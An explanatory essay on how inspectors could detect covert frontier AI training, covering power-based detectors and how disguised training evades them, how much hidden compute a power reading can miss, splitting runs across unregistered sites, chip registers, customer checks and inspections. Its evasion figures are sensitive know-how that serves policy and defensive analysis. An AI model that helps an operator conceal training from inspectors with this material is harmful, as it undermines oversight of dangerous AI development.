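If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an honest site would set off an average of 2.88 false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Inspectors watching 200 such sites would have 576 false alarms to investigate each day. Covert runs are rare, so nearly every alert would be false.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one decision about the whole run. For each window, they calculate *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows that scored at least as high. They convert *p* into a multiplier, 1/(2√*p*), and keep a running product of the multipliers through the day. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000.

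A window with a *p* of 1%, for example, multiplies the total by 5. Five such windows in a row bring it to 3,125 and set off the alarm after 25 minutes. An ordinary window with a *p* of 50% multiplies the total by 0.7, so an isolated odd reading soon loses its effect. At an honest site the total tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long inspectors watch. The 200 honest sites would then produce an expected 0.2 false alarms in total at most, compared with 576 a day.

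That guarantee assumes false alarms in different windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without the hidden run, the test gave three false alarms, close to the expected two. A real site with a persistent cyclic load could trigger many more, because the same load would raise the score in every window.

Combining windows also helps detect disguised training. Only one of the eight disguises Kimpson and colleagues tried hid a large share of windows, and only at its most extreme settings. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the test over the whole run still caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

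Windows from the same run are similar, so a run missed in one tends to be missed in the next. If each window instead had an independent 27% chance of revealing the run, a day of observation would catch practically all runs. For most of the 13% of runs that remained undetected, the evidence did not build up at all, so longer observation would not have helped. Inspectors would need a different kind of check to find those runs.

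The strongest disguise also took 93% more compute to reach the same result in small-scale training, or 81% more after the researchers tuned it. At 93%, a run that costs $140 million to rent would cost about $270 million. Another form of the disguise took 267% more compute, and within six hours the test had caught every run that used it. These percentages come from a model with only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

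### How much computing can a power reading miss?

Even if inspectors can't recognise the type of work, they can use the electricity bill to calculate a limit on how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that this limit is loose when it is based on power alone.

Energy readings are hard to interpret because one operation can use very different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mainly with the numerical precision of the calculation, and still by a factor of two when the precision was known. Suppose the declared work could have used anywhere from 1 to 2 megawatt-hours, and the meter reads 2. Inspectors can't tell whether the declared work used all of that energy, or used only 1 megawatt-hour while the other went to something else.

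Kimpson and colleagues express the work a chip could hide as a percentage of the most operations it could do in the same time at the declared precision. The theoretical maximum is 116%, which exceeds 100% because the chip does some other kinds of arithmetic faster. In tests on real chips, runs with hidden work worth up to 41% of capacity used no more energy than runs that did only the declared work.

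Inspectors who know more can set a lower ceiling. The last column of the table applies each share to 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, which could do at most about 8.5 × 10²⁶ operations. These figures are only illustrative, because the study measured single A100s and gives no limit for a whole facility.

| What inspectors know or assume, cumulatively | Hidden work they can't rule out | At 100,000 H100s over 100 days |
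|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the precision of the declared work | 116% | 9.9 × 10²⁶ operations |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it | 34% | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Any hidden work resembles a realistic AI workload | 7.1% | 6.1 × 10²⁵ |
| The chips stay in use throughout | 5.9% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |

The largest improvement comes from repeating the declared work on trusted chips, which Cankaya's sealed audit would do anyway. But inspectors would also need to know how fast the operator's chips were running, and no method for finding this out is ready to use. Without that information, the ceiling stays at about 100%.

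Even if every condition in the table is met, an operator could still hide about half of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on the 100,000 chips. A company with 1.7 million H100s could hide more than eight full runs of that size within the same 5.9%.

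## Which designs carry over to frontier AI training, and which do not?

Power meters and chip counters help only at sites that inspectors already know about, and even there they can miss a large training run. Checks borrowed from DNA synthesis, nuclear safeguards and banking might detect some of the training these tools miss. How well they would work depends on how closely covert training resembles the offences they were designed to detect.

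### Six conditions for finding a rare offender

A check works best at a chokepoint with few suppliers and few legitimate users. It also works better when the forbidden act leaves a sign that stays recognisable from year to year, when the checkers have a list of known hazards and learn of their mistakes, and when offenders fear being caught. The scores in the table are rough judgements.

| Condition | DNA orders | Nuclear material | Bank payments | Covert frontier training |
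|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Partial | Good | Poor | Good for chips, partial for cloud services |
| Few legitimate users | Good | Good | Poor | Good for the largest runs, poor for AI chips in general |
| A stable, recognisable sign | Good for known sequences | Good | Poor | Partial, because training methods keep changing |
| A known list of hazards | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Feedback on errors | Partial | Good for declared material, poor for hidden plants | Poor | Poor so far |
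| An offender who fears capture | Partial, since a lone attacker may not | Usually good | Usually good | Usually good |

These designs carry over best to covert AI training where they rely on having few suppliers to monitor. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare chips with the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters agree to control. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of those goods, while some steps in AI chip production depend on a single company.

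This advantage may not last. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that chip production will stay concentrated enough for such controls until some time between 2032 and 2036. The most ambitious controls, such as tamper-resistant meters built into the chips, would take six to eight years or more to develop and install, so they could arrive too late.

The list of hazards scores worst. A DNA supplier can compare an order with known pathogens, but nobody can list the dangerous AI models before someone trains them. Inspectors also cannot measure a model's danger directly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Regulators therefore use compute as a stand-in. Baker and colleagues warn that even a perfectly verified limit on compute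 may not address the risk that motivated it.

Designers of detection methods get little real-world feedback because no covert frontier training run has been publicly confirmed. They have to test their methods on runs they stage or simulate themselves.

### Are chips like plutonium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, so that governments can track them and keep them from rogue actors. Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is in general use, that it has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree.

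The point about general use is largely right. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas companies in every industry use AI. Nuclear technology also has a line between civil and military programmes, and AI has no comparable one. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) overstates how sharp that line is when it says that only bomb-makers need bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, since commercial plants also separate plutonium. The best response is to exempt ordinary use. Baker and colleagues exclude nearly everyone by limiting their proposals to activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months.

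Horowitz and Kahn see withholding chips as difficult, citing the large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips and expecting Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This is a better comparison than plutonium because the chip is the machine that does the processing. Like chips, centrifuges are manufactured equipment that a determined state can learn to build. Inspectors already try to track centrifuges, with mixed success, as the missing inventory in Iran shows. Chips are harder to follow across borders than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

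Sastry and colleagues concede a more serious difference. Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs uranium to build one, but someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it. Controls on chips can affect whether and when someone trains a dangerous model, but not who has it afterwards.

Compute thresholds are so contentious because of the third argument, about degrees. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a country's strategic position, so the IAEA can define 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity and keep that figure for decades. But there is no amount of compute at which a model suddenly becomes a strategic weapon, so regulators have to choose a threshold by judgement and keep revising it.

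Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This approach suits companies that sell AI products openly, but it would do little to find a rogue actor, because such bodies mostly deal with operators who come forward.

Critics also object that states do not agree on the danger of AI the way they did on the danger of nuclear weapons, and that the IAEA has failed anyway. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that the key states agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The reply about agreement is the weaker one, because states can agree that a technology is dangerous and still each want it first.

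*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Failed nuclear policies also offer lessons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A chip register run by the United States would face the same suspicion.

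### Doing more with less compute

How often regulators would have to lower a threshold depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months at the fastest rate, or just over three years at the slowest.

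The range is wide because progress is hard to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates, including one, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

Meanwhile, the largest runs keep growing, so a regulator who wants to watch only the leading developers has to raise the threshold. A regulator worried about a particular capability has to lower it, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

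Algorithmic progress may be less of a problem with small operators, such as someone with a few ordinary computers, than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. It estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade at 2023 compute levels, but perhaps only 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is one ten-billionth of California's legal threshold, so this finding does little to reduce concern about companies that train at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵.

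Some training also adds far more capability per operation than the rest. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through problems step by step. This extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for the initial training of GPT-4o, yet o1 did much better than GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions. A rule based on total operations would barely distinguish the two models.

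Supporters of compute controls accept much of this. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such controls may influence when a capability spreads and to whom, but not whether it spreads, so society would have to use the delay to prepare. Ansari concludes that regulators will eventually need to test what models can do as well as count the operations used to train them. Those tests work only on models that developers submit, so compute remains the main thing inspectors can look for when a training run is covert.

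### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also undermine thresholds by dividing a run among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May 2026, concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold while keeping each site too small to need registration.

The May study tests the strictest proposal its author could find, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The study's author works at MIRI, the same institute as Scher and Abecassis, so the criticism comes from a supporter.

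| Threshold | Where it applies | Cost of hardware | Number of sites | Conventional run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed ban by Scher and colleagues | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | About 4,700 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The result is less alarming for the largest training runs, as the last column shows. A developer who spent $3.8 billion to pass 10²⁶ FLOP would get a model no better than one trained conventionally with about a fifth of the compute.

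The estimates for the largest training runs are the least certain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP extrapolates to about twice that size, and the estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP to about 200 times. The study also assumes that the developer has up to two years and enough good training data. It is strong evidence that a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to enforce through registration alone, but much weaker evidence about training at the frontier.

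Using more sites also means more people could report the violation. Suppose one person at each site knows about it and has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 0.2% with two sites, 3% with 34 and 99% with 4,700. The numbers are invented, but they show why whistleblowers protect much better against a large dispersed run than a small one.

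The study recommends that owners register any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which together have 1,280 gigabytes. It estimates that this rule would raise the cost of an illicit model at 10²⁵ FLOP by about half, and that the developer would need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality. With 170 sites instead of 34, the chance of a report in the example rises from 3% to 16%.

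Standard research workstations and eight-chip servers would stay below the limit, and the study rates the burden on other people as low. But the rule would cover far more companies and universities than one aimed at frontier training runs, because 16 H100s cost only about $400,000.

The study rates whistleblower programmes and chip registers with location checks as highly effective against non-state developers. Against states, it rates the registers as moderately effective and the whistleblower programmes as weak. It finds internet traffic monitoring, the option closest to mass surveillance, almost useless against either.

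### Customer checks and reports

Customer checks transfer well to companies that rent out chips. The checks add noticeably to the price of a synthetic gene, but if a cloud provider spent $10,000 investigating a customer who wanted $140 million of computing, it would add less than 0.01% to the bill. Egan and Heim have proposed a workable design, and Ansari considers it achievable in the near term.

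Ansari also gives the main argument against relying on such checks, which is that a company with its own data centre needs no intermediary, whereas money launderers usually need a bank. A customer refused in one country may also find a provider in another. Customer checks can therefore find rogue actors who rent computing power, if most large providers take part and can reliably verify who owns a company.

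Threshold reports need the same cooperation between providers, because a customer can split a training run among them. Seferis and Fist think providers could detect this by pooling their records. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, agree that detection would be difficult without such sharing, and consider low-communication training a growing threat to detection. Rahman and Tajdari add that the scheme fails if individual providers can't recognise training on their own chips.

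The reports would also have to be checkable. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. The threshold would also need regular review so that it doesn't become outdated, as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports has. If these conditions were met, a threshold report would give an official good reason to ask questions, but the absence of a report would still be poor evidence that nobody is training a frontier model.

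An employee who becomes suspicious can catch a case that a threshold misses, as happened when Larry Wayne Harris kept telephoning about the plague bacteria he had ordered. But cloud providers might file too many reports, as banks do.

Suspicion reports could work better for AI training than for banking, because few cloud customers are large enough to train a frontier model. Suppose ten providers each have 50 such customers and report one in ten of them each year. An agency receiving those 50 reports could investigate every one and tell the provider what it found, which banks seldom learn about their own reports. Suspicion reports are therefore worth copying only for the largest customers, and only if the agency has to reply. Even then, cloud staff would start with little idea of what to look for, since none of them has knowingly seen a covert training run.

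### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Inspectors can count chips exactly, so material accounting for chips needs no allowance for measurement error. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja propose that governments get production and sales records from the leading chip makers and compare them with the compute that AI projects declare. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check.

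The difficulty is the chips that companies have already sold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how many could not be quickly located, and notes that some may be in sensitive military facilities. Suppose a register covers 10 million H100s and 1% of them cannot be located. Those 100,000 chips could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time in 100 days.

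A chip register would also have to include Chinese manufacturers, which no foreign government can compel to take part. It is the most promising design against companies and against states that import their chips, and the sooner it starts, the fewer chips will be missing from it. But it shows only where chips are, so someone would still have to find out what they are computing.

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that isn't ready. Choussat and Khoja take this furthest with what they call whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff, and have read-only access to code, internal messages and records of computing jobs. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

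Rival states have accepted each other's inspectors before. For years after 2011, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces at short notice, up to 18 times a year. But those inspectors counted warheads and missiles, which reveals far less than reading a company's code. Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks China could not accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

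Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies leak so badly that rival states can steal most of their secrets anyway. This is not very persuasive, because a government that suspects theft can try to stop it, and few would respond by admitting inspectors from the states they suspect. Short visits to count chips and check declared work, with managed access to protect secrets, seem more acceptable than permanent inspectors.

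Refusing an inspection would at least be informative. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as they may in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. Iran's recent history shows how slowly this can work. Inspections therefore carry over if states consent to them and inspectors can choose the time and learn about undeclared sites from another source.

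### Testing the checks themselves

An outside body could verify software that detects training, as NIST is to do for DNA screening tools.

A fair test of a detector would need recordings from real frontier clusters. The test set could go out of date within months, because a new chip or training method can change the pattern of power use that quickly, whereas a list of pathogens grows slowly. An official certificate could then do harm by leading inspectors to trust a detector that no longer worked. Verified detectors are a sensible aim if companies supply the recordings and the testing body repeats its tests often, but they are not yet a basis for enforcing a treaty.

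Red-team tests need fewer preconditions. An inspectorate could send an authorised test customer to a cloud provider, just as testers place orders with DNA suppliers, and see whether anyone verified the customer's identity or reported it. Renting 29,000 H100s for a day would cost about $1.4 million, but a test of the customer check alone could stop before the rental began.

Sastry and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model for trials between rival states. In that experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union showed that seismographs could detect nuclear tests. A similar joint trial could measure the probability of detecting training in a declared data centre.

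Routine tests are the easiest of these designs to copy, and without them nobody can tell how well the other checks work. However, these tests could not measure the chance of finding a secret site in a hostile country.

### Rules tied to public money

The American rule that grant holders must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers has force because many customers are universities that can't afford to lose their grants. Most frontier developers pay for their computing with private money, so the threat of losing grants would mean little to them, and a rogue actor wouldn't apply for one.

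*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a closer equivalent, in which participating states would share pools of compute, and a serious or repeated violator would lose access and could face export controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain, in which states accept safeguards and receive help with civil nuclear technology. For this to work, the shared pools would have to be large enough for companies or states to depend on them. Countries with little compute of their own might well accept such an offer, but the United States and China need shared compute the least.

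Governments have more influence over cloud providers, which compete for public contracts. A rule requiring bidders to check all their large customers, including private ones, would extend customer checks without a general law. It would still miss providers that don't want government business, just as the DNA policy misses suppliers that don't sell to grant holders.

### Is a lone person a realistic target?

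Training controls are a poor way to stop an individual. Renting the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $140 million, which very few people could pay. If efficiency keeps improving by a factor of two to six a year, and chips keep providing about 37% more computing per dollar each year, the cost of training an equally capable model would fall to $100,000 in roughly three and a half to seven years. It could take longer if efficiency gains are smaller at low levels of compute.

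Sastry and colleagues warn that anyone with moderate expertise can start from released weights, so an individual would have little reason to wait. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it, according to work that Ansari cites, and is so common that regulators could not practically track it. Customer checks with a threshold low enough to detect one person adapting a model would also cover many students, researchers and small companies. The scale would be close to that of bank monitoring, and there would be even less to distinguish the guilty from everyone else.

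For lone actors, the useful controls come before and after training. No one can recall a model's weights once they are public, but developers decide whether to release them and can secure those they keep. Frontier models can take up terabytes, which may make it easier to notice someone transferring a copy out without authorisation.

After that, the remaining chokepoints are physical. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen still has to obtain the DNA, so a supplier that screens orders may offer more protection than any register of chips. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the danger is established, because it is uncertain how much AI helps unskilled people build such weapons. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile either way, because it also stops people who never used AI.

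Training controls could detect one kind of lone actor, an employee of a large developer who starts an unauthorised run on the company's own chips. Such a person might resemble the suspect in the anthrax letters, who worked at a laboratory that already had anthrax. Customer checks and chip registers would show nothing unusual, because the chips would be where they belong. The employer's own records of computing jobs offer the best chance of finding such a run, although a colleague may be the first to notice that 29,000 chips are unexpectedly busy.
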